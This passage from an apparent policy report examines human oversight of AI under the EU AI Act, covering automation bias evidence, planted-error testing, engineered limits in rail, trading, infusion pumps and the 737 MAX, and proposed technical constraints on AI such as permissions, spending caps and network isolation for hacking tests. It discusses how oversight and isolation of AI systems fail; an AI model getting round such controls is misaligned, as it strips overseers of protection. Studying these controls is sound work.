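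*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across experiments. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to care about the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal job. Evidence of the bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work, as they did in all four studies that found none. However, the mammography study suggests that expertise alone is not enough, because even its most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong ratings.

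California's requirement to analyse the output comes closest to regulating how a reviewer thinks. But an employee can decide to agree with the software and then write a convincing reason. Records do not prevent mistakes by themselves, though they give an authority the many decisions it would need to detect automation bias.

The test in the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling avoids the question of whether people are aware of automation bias, because it depends on how strongly the final decision draws on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could therefore meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Its employees might know about automation bias and follow the score anyway.

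### What regulators' guidance adds

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide that gives organisations a way to test the requirement in Article 14(4)(b). It recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce deliberate mistakes in a test environment so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice them. For example, the software might propose a grant that doesn't match a family's income, and the official should mark it as wrong and enter the right amount.

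This divides the work more sensibly than the Act does, because the provider builds the test and the deployer gives it to the people who will do the job. AESIA also wants staff training to end with an assessment and the system to record what it proposed and what the person finally did.

Some of the Spanish advice could make automation bias worse. AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. Having to approve hundreds of proposals a day, nearly all of them correct, encourages an official to stop reading them.

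The EDPS gives a longer list of remedies: show staff examples of the system's failures, ask them to decide before they see its answer, give them enough time, test their attention during the work and add a second reviewer. It also wants outside auditors to check how far staff depend on the system. It offers little trial evidence for most of these measures.

### Training and warnings

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half,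 the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Error-free advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The reasoning scores are averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the three with faulty advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial, adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. So the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

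In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from automation bias. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may come from correct recommendations helping the first group rather than wrong ones harming the second.

Showing people the system's failures may work better than teaching them about AI in general. The EDPS cites research in which this reduced automation bias, but does not say by how much. The clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries so well had first seen examples of their AI's mistakes. That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of clinicians who hadn't seen the examples.

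Warnings have worked less well. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who knew that their AI might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as others followed the fair version. The two groups had different AI systems as well as different warnings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the warning's effect, but it does show that people can receive a clear warning and still be no more selective about following the AI.

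*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* suggests why awareness may not be enough. It compared 185 medical students' diagnoses before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI's influence on them higher than students whose accuracy did not change did. They apparently noticed the influence but could not reliably tell whether it was good or bad. An overseer in that position could meet the awareness requirement in Article 14(4)(b) and still not know which outputs to reject. Telling all 185 students to resist the AI might have prevented some of the 26 declines, but also some of the 65 improvements.

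### Explanations

Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers interpret the output. Explanations are one way to do this, but the evidence on whether they help people catch mistakes is mixed. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Some received recommendations from a machine-learning system, with various kinds of explanation. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

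Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations can reduce over-reliance if the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. Simple explanations therefore helped in one setting and did harm in another.

The difference may be whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check. A bank employee can check "Refused because the applicant earns €900 a month" against a payslip, but has nothing to check "Refused because the applicant resembles previous defaulters" against, though it sounds just as reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which supports this reading. Providers might do better to link each output to the evidence for it than to describe how the model works.

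### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The EDPS suggests that staff record their own decision before they see the system's recommendation, unless the task is urgent. A recruiter, for example, would rank the candidates before seeing the software's ranking. This ensures that someone has considered the case independently.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't guarantee that people will stick to a correct answer. The medical students gave their own diagnoses before they used AI, and 26 of them (14%) still ended up less accurate. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it cannot show whether deciding first helped.

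The method also makes automation bias visible. If the log contains the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, an auditor can count how often reviewers abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, as in the knee study.

The main drawback is that the software saves the bank little time if the employee has to assess every loan application fully before seeing the software's output. A bank could instead use the method on a random sample of applications, which would measure the bias but not prevent it in the other cases.

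### Planted errors

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends Threat Image Projection, a technique used in X-ray baggage screening, as a model for AI oversight. A computer adds fake weapons to the images at unpredictable times during real work, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one.

AESIA, by contrast, wants deliberate errors only in test environments, because an error planted in a live system could cause real harm. The two positions can be reconciled. A welfare agency should not attach a false fraud flag to a real claimant, but it could add invented claimants with false flags to the queue and block any payments or letters in their names. This would test caseworkers under normal conditions, and nobody would lose money if a caseworker missed the error.

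Planted errors should also give reviewers more reason to check drafts. In Lijo's model from the previous section, a sensible reviewer does not check an AI that is wrong in only 0.5% of drafts. Suppose an employer adds enough false drafts to raise the apparent error rate to 2%, and reviewers care as much about missing a planted error as a real one. The model then predicts that they will spend 4.3 minutes on each draft and catch 58% of the errors. The share of real drafts still wrong after review would fall from 0.5% to about 0.2%. The employer would have to pay for the extra review time, including the time spent on planted drafts.

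This is a prediction rather than a trial result, and it assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones. Officials who learn to spot absurdly large grants may still miss a plausible amount that the software calculated from the wrong year's income.

### Time limits and double checks

Time pressure is an obvious cause of poor review. If the caseworker at the welfare agency has to review 400 flags in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the limit should be 48 a day. Targets can do as much damage as caseloads. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

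A caseload limit would make careful review possible but wouldn't ensure it. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, and faulty advice still lowered their scores.

Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers miss the same false face matches. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of false matches, two together catch 64%, because 60% of 60% get past both. But suppose half of the false matches involve people who look so alike that no reviewer can tell them apart, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the rest. One reviewer still catches 40% of the total, but two catch only 48%.

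Two reviewers may also influence each other. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. A parallel check prevents the second reviewer from deferring to the first, though both may still defer to the machine. Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a match "separately", which suggests a parallel check, but it does not expressly forbid the second person from seeing the first's answer.

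A second reviewer also increases the number of correct matches that are rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 2% of correct matches and both must confirm a match, the organisation loses almost 4% of them. A stadium might then admit a few more banned spectators, which is probably better than turning away innocent ones. In a hospital, requiring two people to confirm every alarm could be dangerous.

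### Testing compliance by checklist or by experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can run an experiment to measure how many faulty outputs overseers detect and correct while monitoring the system for a set period.

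*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed checklist, produced with a bank, that turns the Act's requirements into questions for developers of recruitment software. Punzi and colleagues found that a company that builds its product on somebody else's language model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to answer these questions, and would also find it hard to tell recruiters where the model tends to go wrong. They leave a quantitative evaluation of the checklist to future work.

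An organisation can pass a checklist without catching any errors. The doctors in Pakistan would probably have satisfied every item on automation bias, because they had completed a long course, knew about the limits of language models and were free to ignore the advice.

An experiment measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it needs many faulty outputs. Suppose the welfare agency wants to know whether a new screen raises the share of errors that caseworkers catch from 40% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 97 errors for each version of the screen. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, caseworkers would have to review about 19,400 files in total. Planting errors in one file in five cuts this to about 970 files, or about 160 hours at ten minutes a file. The agency would actually need more files than this, because several decisions by the same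 caseworker provide less information than decisions by different people.

Planting so many errors may also make oversight look better than it is in ordinary use, because a caseworker who finds a mistake in every fifth file will stay more alert than one who finds a mistake in every hundredth. Langer and colleagues add that experiments require expertise in psychology and that the results may not carry over to another workplace. Experiments also do not settle disputes about fairness, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat them after it updates the system or changes its staff.

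Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist does not give a clear answer. AESIA's forced error mode would make a small experiment practical. If staff catch 20 of 30 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about a half to four-fifths. A test of this size is too imprecise to compare two screens, but precise enough to identify an office that catches almost nothing.

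According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. These conditions can help explain why oversight fails. An office might need a clearer screen, a more experienced reviewer or an override button that takes effect in time, none of which another reminder about automation bias would provide.

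Testing is harder for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal. A planted error in an agent's finished report would not show whether the overseer could have stopped the agent from deleting the wrong file an hour earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' mistakes, and that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. It adds that testing multi-step behaviour costs so much more than testing single answers that most deployers could not afford reliable coverage.

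## Does experience in other industries support engineered limits over human vigilance?

Experience in other industries mostly supports engineered limits, which hold whether or not anyone is paying attention, but only for certain kinds of hazard. These limits work best when a machine can measure the danger and respond safely, as a train does by braking. When the machine measures wrongly and has no safe response, an automatic safeguard can cause a disaster, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

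### The evidence behind the ranking

The hierarchy of controls rests more on professional agreement than on measurement. In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"* quotes Ralph Barnett, an engineer who promoted the product-safety version early on, as admitting in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research" and that many counterexamples disprove it as a general rule. He pointed out that cars and aircraft have hundreds of hazards that nobody can design out or guard against, and that a separate warning for each would produce too many for any of them to work.

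Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, make the same complaint about their whole field. They argue that safety researchers keep developing theories but rarely test whether the resulting measures prevent accidents, so nobody has good evidence for preferring one way of managing safety to another.

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) gave the fullest answer to that complaint two years later. It reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials. The others compared workplaces that had adopted a measure with those that had not, or followed injury rates over several years.

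The table gives some of their results. A figure of 0.5 means roughly half as many injuries or accidents as without the measure. If the range in the last column includes 1, the measure may have had no effect.

| Measure | Injuries or accidents compared with no measure | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Safer blood-sampling needles, old ones removed | 0.20 | 0.07–0.55 |
| Tree-cutting machines instead of chainsaws | 0.27 | 0.14–0.52 |
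| Safer hospital needles, old ones removed | 0.49 | 0.43–0.56 |
| Safer hospital syringes, old ones still available | 0.78 | 0.65–0.93 |
| Group discussions among drivers | 0.53 | 0.36–0.77 |
| Teaching workers about hazards (three studies) | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 |
| Safety campaign among drivers | 1.39 | 0.96–2.01 |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls, among which they count elimination and substitution, reduce injuries more than other approaches. Measures aimed at individual workers, such as teaching, coaching and physical training, mostly had little or no effect.

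The needle studies are the most useful for judging the argument about vigilance because they all involve the same hazard. In two hospital studies, injuries fell by half or more when managers removed the old needles. In a Texas hospital where staff could still use the old devices, injuries fell by only about a fifth. The hospitals differed in other ways, but the pattern fits NIOSH's reason for the ranking.

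The same seems to be true of laws. A US law requiring safer needles cut injuries by about a third, but a rule requiring training for surface miners produced no convincing reduction, and neither did laws requiring safety education for young tractor drivers.

### Where the evidence is weaker

Some measures from the bottom of the hierarchy worked very well. A Norwegian metalworking firm made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who still refused to wear it after two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. This was one firm with no comparison group, but few engineering controls in the review did as well.

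The firm had an advantage over employers of AI reviewers, because a supervisor can see whether a worker is wearing goggles but not whether a caseworker is thinking about the file on the screen.

Administrative measures also differ greatly in effectiveness. The Swedish telephone company Televerket tried four approaches with its drivers. Group discussions roughly halved accidents, and a bonus that shrank with each accident cut them by about a quarter. Skills training also helped, while a safety campaign did not. Some of the improvement may not be real, because drivers who stood to lose a bonus had a reason not to report accidents. Still, a regulator who knew only that a measure was "administrative" could not have predicted its effect.

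Liberati and colleagues make a similar objection about the hierarchy's use in hospitals. They argue that it does not account for how well a control fits the hazard, and that it puts all training in one category, from lectures to realistic simulations. If nurses make mistakes because they do not know a procedure, teaching it to them may work better than new equipment.

The review has several gaps that limit what it can prove:

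- Dyreborg and colleagues rated 42% of the evaluations as low quality, and their search ended in July 2015.
- They found only two studies of what they called administrative controls, and judged the evidence insufficient. One was about robberies in liquor stores and the other about how nurses handle needles. Neither tested anything like a person monitoring a machine.
- Few studies compared two tiers directly. In one randomised trial in hospital wards, both safer needles and a one-hour discussion seemed to reduce injuries, but neither effect was statistically significant. In a study of builders' nail guns, a safer trigger prevented more injuries than training did in every year.
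- The categories are debatable. One of the best results for engineering controls came from surgeons who wore two pairs of gloves, and NIOSH lists gloves as personal protective equipment.
- For engineering controls followed for more than three years, they found only limited evidence of a small effect, although the tree-cutting machines did very well over that period.

The review therefore supports the top of the hierarchy much better than the order of the lower tiers. It also deals with injuries such as cuts and falls, so its figures don't directly measure how a hard limit compares with a person watching for rare faults. The best evidence for that comparison comes from industries that used to rely on someone's attention and then built in a limit.

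### Train control after Chatsworth

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train near Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died, including the engineer driving the commuter train, and ambulances took 102 people to hospital. According to *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the engineer missed the signal because he was texting, which the rules forbade. The NTSB added that an automatic system would have stopped the train before the signal.

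The safeguards at Chatsworth were a signal light the engineer had to notice and a rule about phones he had to obey. Some other American lines already had devices that applied the brakes if an engineer failed to acknowledge a signal. These were an improvement, but an engineer could acknowledge a signal out of habit and still fail to obey it.

Positive train control removes that weakness. As the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) explains, equipment on the track and the train monitors the train's location, its speed limit and how far the dispatcher has authorised it to travel. If the train exceeds either limit, the system slows or stops it. The engineer still drives, and a careful engineer should rarely notice the system.

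The NTSB had recommended studying automatic control since 1970, after a 1969 collision in Connecticut. Congress made it mandatory less than five weeks after Chatsworth, on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic cargoes. Congress later extended the original deadline from the end of 2015 to 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that qualified. In December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that required it.

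The cost was very high for the number of lives at stake. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated it at about $14 billion, and had told Congress in 2004 that the costs outweighed the direct safety benefits. In the ten years to February 2016, 256 rail passengers and workers died from all causes. Even if train control prevented every such death for 20 years, which it cannot, installation would cost about $27 million per death prevented. US transport officials at the time generally valued preventing a death at around $10 million.

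That calculation omits injuries, damage to trains and harm to people outside the railway. In 2005, for example, a misdirected train hit a parked one and released chlorine gas, which killed nine people and forced 5,400 from their homes. The calculation also omits the system's maintenance costs, which would make the balance of costs and benefits worse.

Train control does not address the main causes of death on American railways either. About 95% of the 7,695 people who died in the same ten years were trespassing on the tracks or were at road crossings. The Congressional Research Service notes that sensors at crossings, which Congress did not require, could make trains brake for a stranded car and might save more lives than preventing collisions between trains.

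In 1998, the Federal Railroad Administration also warned that if expensive safety equipment forced passenger railways to cut services, some passengers would travel by less safe means. Equipment that makes each train safer can still increase deaths if it puts more people on the roads.

Engineered limits sometimes improve efficiency as well as safety. When OSHA restricted cotton dust in textile mills, it did not let employers comply simply by handing out masks. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the rule had sped up the introduction of modern machinery, which lowered workers' exposure and greatly improved productivity. A more advanced form of train control could similarly have let railroads run more trains and use less fuel, but none chose it, partly because it cost more and partly because they were struggling to meet the deadline.

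The number of lives the system has saved is hard to measure because the accidents it prevents were already rare. The NTSB (2021) investigated 154 of them between 1969 and 2019, or about three a year. But those accidents show that vigilance failed repeatedly over 50 years, even among trained professionals. Train engineers' own lives were at risk, so they had far more reason to stay alert than a caseworker who approves a wrong fraud flag.

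### Limits on stock market orders

Stock trading can be too fast for anyone to supervise. Until 2010, some American brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. A mistake in a client's software could create enormous debts before anyone at the broker saw it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, banned this practice with its market access rule in November 2010. Brokers must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker, not the client, must control these limits. Each check delays an order slightly, which matters to firms that compete on speed, and a limit that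 is too low will block good trades.

On 1 August 2012, a year after brokers had to start complying, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's order against the firm describes the sequence:

1. Knight installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight.
2. The new software reused an old setting. On the eighth server, that setting activated a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
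3. The old program no longer recognised when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades.
4. Engineers tried to solve the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to make the same mistake.

Knight had relied on people where a limit might have helped. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool displayed positions after each trade but gave no automatic warning. It also did not show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them.

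The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with positions worth more than $6.5 billion. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under the rule.

The Knight case is good evidence for hard limits but poor evidence for the rule that requires them, because the firm had not built an effective limit even though the law was in force. However, an inspector could have discovered this beforehand by sending an oversized order through a test system. No equally simple test would show whether the person watching the monitor would notice a problem.

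### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup in London can be used to compare hard and soft limits in the same transaction. An operator cannot pass a hard limit but can dismiss a soft limit, which is a warning.

On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He typed the figure into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, and created an order worth $444 billion. Britain's financial regulators, who fined the bank in 2024, reported what happened next:

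| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader created | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits | $255 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The software displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss the whole list without scrolling down. Barnett had described this problem in 1985, arguing that a large number of warnings destroys their effect. The bank had no hard limit that would have rejected the entire order, although an order worth thousands of times what the trader intended would have been easy to recognise as a mistake.

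Share prices fell briefly across Europe. Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

Human intervention also prevented a great deal of harm. The trader cancelled the order when less than 1% of the $189 billion had gone through. He had time because the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. At Knight, where the software traded as fast as it could, engineers trying to help made things worse. A person can be an effective backup only if the system is slow enough for them to work out what has gone wrong.

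### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, and a nurse who types 50 instead of 5 could kill the patient. Newer pumps store normal dose ranges for a library of drugs. A soft limit requires the nurse to confirm an unusual dose, and a hard limit prevents the pump from delivering a dangerous one.

The evidence for these pumps is mixed. In *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients*, Rothschild and colleagues (2005) switched the pumps' warnings on and off for alternating periods in a heart surgery unit and found no significant difference in serious medication errors. Nurses could bypass the drug library, and often did, so the safeguard still depended partly on their choosing to use it.

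*Benefits and Risks of Using Smart Pumps to Reduce Medication Error Rates*, a research review by Ohashi and colleagues (2014), found that the pumps reduced programming errors but did not eliminate them. Most of the reduction came from hard limits, because nurses overrode so many of the soft ones.

Hospitals cannot make every limit hard, because a cancer patient who has taken strong painkillers for months may need a dose that would stop another patient's breathing. If the pump blocks that dose, the patient suffers while staff look for a way around the limit. Hard limits suit doses that would be wrong for everybody, but a nurse or doctor has to judge doses that fall between those and the normal range.

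### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a manufacturer cannot call a car self-driving if its safety depends on an attentive driver. The government-appointed law reformers who recommended the scheme were concerned that people find passively monitoring a task harder than doing it.

Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the car or the road in order to intervene immediately. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel this way safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

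Responsibility depends on which side of the line the system falls:

- **Driver assistance.** A car may steer and brake by itself on a motorway while the driver has to keep watching the road. The person in the seat is still the driver and is legally responsible if the car speeds or hits someone.
- **Self-driving.** When an authorised feature is switched on, the person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge". They generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. A company that the government has approved, usually the manufacturer or software developer, has to make sure that the car continues to drive safely and legally, and the regulator can penalise it if the car does not.

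The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. The car may also signal them to take over, for example before it leaves the motorway. It must give them enough time to do so and deal safely with the situation if they fail to respond. If they ignore the signal until the time runs out, they become responsible for the driving again.

Companies also commit an offence if they market a driver-assistance system in a way that could make people think it is self-driving. Drivers who believe this might stop watching the road when they still need to.

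The Act gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the design. If the law holds an inattentive driver responsible for a crash, the manufacturer can respond by adding another warning to the manual, but if the manufacturer is responsible, it has to build a car that drives safely without relying on the driver. Article 14 of the AI Act takes the opposite approach by making people's ability to monitor high-risk systems part of the safety case.

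The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can say yet whether this allocation of responsibility reduces crashes. The allocation may discourage manufacturers from seeking authorisation, since a company that sells only driver assistance can leave the legal responsibility with the driver.

### When the automatic safeguard causes the harm

The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest counterexample to the idea that automatic safeguards are safer than people. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle.

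MCAS took its reading from a single sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly forced the nose down. The Lion Air pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times before they lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing did not mention MCAS in the pilots' manual and told airlines about it only after the first crash. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault as a familiar kind of problem and respond within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. On the flights that crashed, the false reading also set off several other alarms, which made it harder for the crews to identify the cause.

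Human intervention saved the Lion Air aircraft from the same software malfunction the day before it crashed. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the controls enough by hand. When they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again.

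These crashes disprove any general claim that automatic controls are safer than human ones, but they don't support relying on human vigilance either. Boeing accepted a design that could fail because of one faulty sensor, since it expected the pilots to catch the fault. But the pilots had seconds to diagnose a system that nobody had told them about.

American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The revised software compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and it can no longer push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Pilots also had to train for the fault in a simulator. Most of the repair therefore limited the automatic safeguard.

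### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in 1983 why people make poor backups for automated systems. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* was about factories and power stations, but the argument applies wherever a machine does the routine work and a person handles the exceptions.

Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably. The operator is left with the parts designers could not work out how to automate, usually the hardest ones, and also has to monitor the machine. Bainbridge cited research from the 1940s and 1950s finding that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

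When something goes wrong, the operator has to take over a process that is already behaving strangely, using skills that have faded from disuse. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it fails so rarely that the operator gets almost no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training the people who supervise them.

Engineered limits are a form of automation, but they affect people differently from an automated operator. Train control leaves the engineer to drive and steps in only when the train breaks a limit, so the engineer practises every day. A self-driving car does the driving, and a person who has been reading for an hour may then have to take the wheel. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies fully to the car but hardly at all to the train.

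Train control uses machines to guard against human mistakes, whereas Article 14 relies on people to guard against a machine's mistakes, the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. A machine can also guard against another machine's mistakes, as a functioning order limit would have done at Knight.

### What the successful limits have in common

The engineered limits that worked well share several features, which the 737 MAX lacked:

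| Limit | What the machine measures | What it does | Cost of acting by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train control | Position and speed | Stops the train | Delay |
| Order limits | Size and price of orders | Rejects the order | A missed trade |
| Infusion pump | The dose entered | Refuses to start | A late dose, sometimes dangerous |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Wing angle, from one sensor | Pushes the nose down | Possible loss of the aircraft |

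An engineered limit works only if a machine can reliably measure the hazard. Machines can measure a train's speed or the value of an order this way. MCAS also acted on a measurement, but it used only one sensor, so it could not detect a false reading.

The machine must also be able to reach a safe state by itself. A stationary train is usually safe and a rejected order does little harm, so designers can set these limits cautiously and accept some false alarms. An aircraft, by contrast, cannot stop in mid-air. Infusion pumps fall in between, because withholding a drug is safe for some patients and harmful for others.

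Finally, people have to agree on the limit in advance. Everyone accepts that a train should stop at a red signal, and hardly anyone would defend a $444 billion order from one trader. It is harder to set a maximum painkiller dose, because the right amount depends on the patient.

Even with good limits, people must choose the thresholds and deal with the cases that a limit blocks wrongly. Under British trading rules, if a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk staff must verify that particular trade and a designated person must authorise it. The order stays blocked while they decide, so they can take as long as they need.

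## What engineered constraints could the law require of AI, and how reliable are they?

The law could apply the upper three tiers of the hierarchy to AI by banning a use, requiring a simpler system or restricting what a system can do. The easiest restrictions to specify and test are those outside the AI model, such as a bank account that rejects payments above a certain amount. They can be very reliable, but in 2026 an AI company discovered that for months it had been running some hacking tests without the isolation it thought was in place.

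### Banning a use

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This is elimination, the top tier of the hierarchy, because an employer that never installs such software needs nobody to review its results. A ban still relies on people to obey it, but an inspector can spot a banned product more easily than they can spot a reviewer who isn't paying attention.

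In July 2026, the European Union added a ban on AI systems that generate or alter realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban also works as a design requirement. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Providers may not sell a system intended for either purpose. They also may not sell a general image generator that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material for users without significant technical changes, unless it has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards to reliably prevent this. This wording, from the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, in effect requires providers to build in limits.

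The amendment's introductory notes list suitable measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and restricting use. Most of these work without supervision, but the list also includes a complaints procedure, which may require a person to read the complaints. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, though the notes do not give a figure for a sufficient reduction.

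A legislator could reuse this structure for other hazards. For example, a law could ban the sale of software for screening benefit claims unless technical measures reliably prevent it from stopping a payment by itself.

### Requiring a simpler system

A substitution rule might read, "A public authority may not use machine learning to calculate a benefit if a published formula would be about as accurate." Machine learning finds its own patterns in data, and even its developers may struggle to explain a particular result. An official can read a formula, and a claimant can use it to check the calculation.

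Simple systems can still do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme used basic arithmetic to spread people's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied from one fortnight to the next. The error was easy to explain once somebody looked, but by then it had affected a very large number of people.

A formula also cannot read a knee scan. Substitution suits decisions that depend on a few recorded facts, such as age and income.

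### Restricting what a system can do

The table gives six restrictions, with a rule that a legislator could write for each.

| Constraint | Possible rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Software that drafts letters to claimants must have no access to the payment system. | The letters may be wrong. |
| Spending cap | A purchasing agent must be unable to spend more than €500 a day. | It may waste €500 every day. |
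| Rate cap | A benefits system must be unable to suspend more than 50 payments a day. | All 50 suspensions may be wrong. |
| Isolation | Developers must test an AI's hacking skills on a network with no route to the internet. | Somebody may leave a route open. |
| No adverse decisions | Lending software may approve an application or pass it to an employee, but must be unable to refuse it. | The employee may refuse it without reading it. |
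| Abstention | Diagnostic software must give no answer when its confidence is below a tested threshold. | It may be confident and wrong. |

A rate cap limits the harm a fault can do before somebody finds it, though it doesn't improve any single decision. The harm is at most the cap multiplied by the time until discovery. Suppose the welfare agency's software can suspend up to 50 payments each working day, and an analyst audits it every 20 working days and would spot any fault. A fault could then cause at most 1,000 wrongful suspensions between audits. Auditing every five working days would lower the maximum to 250.

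Abstention can make human review more useful by sending people the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. In the earlier loan example, reviewing all 10,000 decisions cut errors only from 500 to 490, because employees caught 40% of the errors but wrongly changed 2% of the correct decisions. If the software instead decided 8,000 cases by itself and passed on the 2,000 in which it had least confidence, the result would depend on how well low confidence predicts error.

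| | 70% of errors are in the 2,000 cases | Errors are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 8,000 cases the software decides | 150 | 400 |
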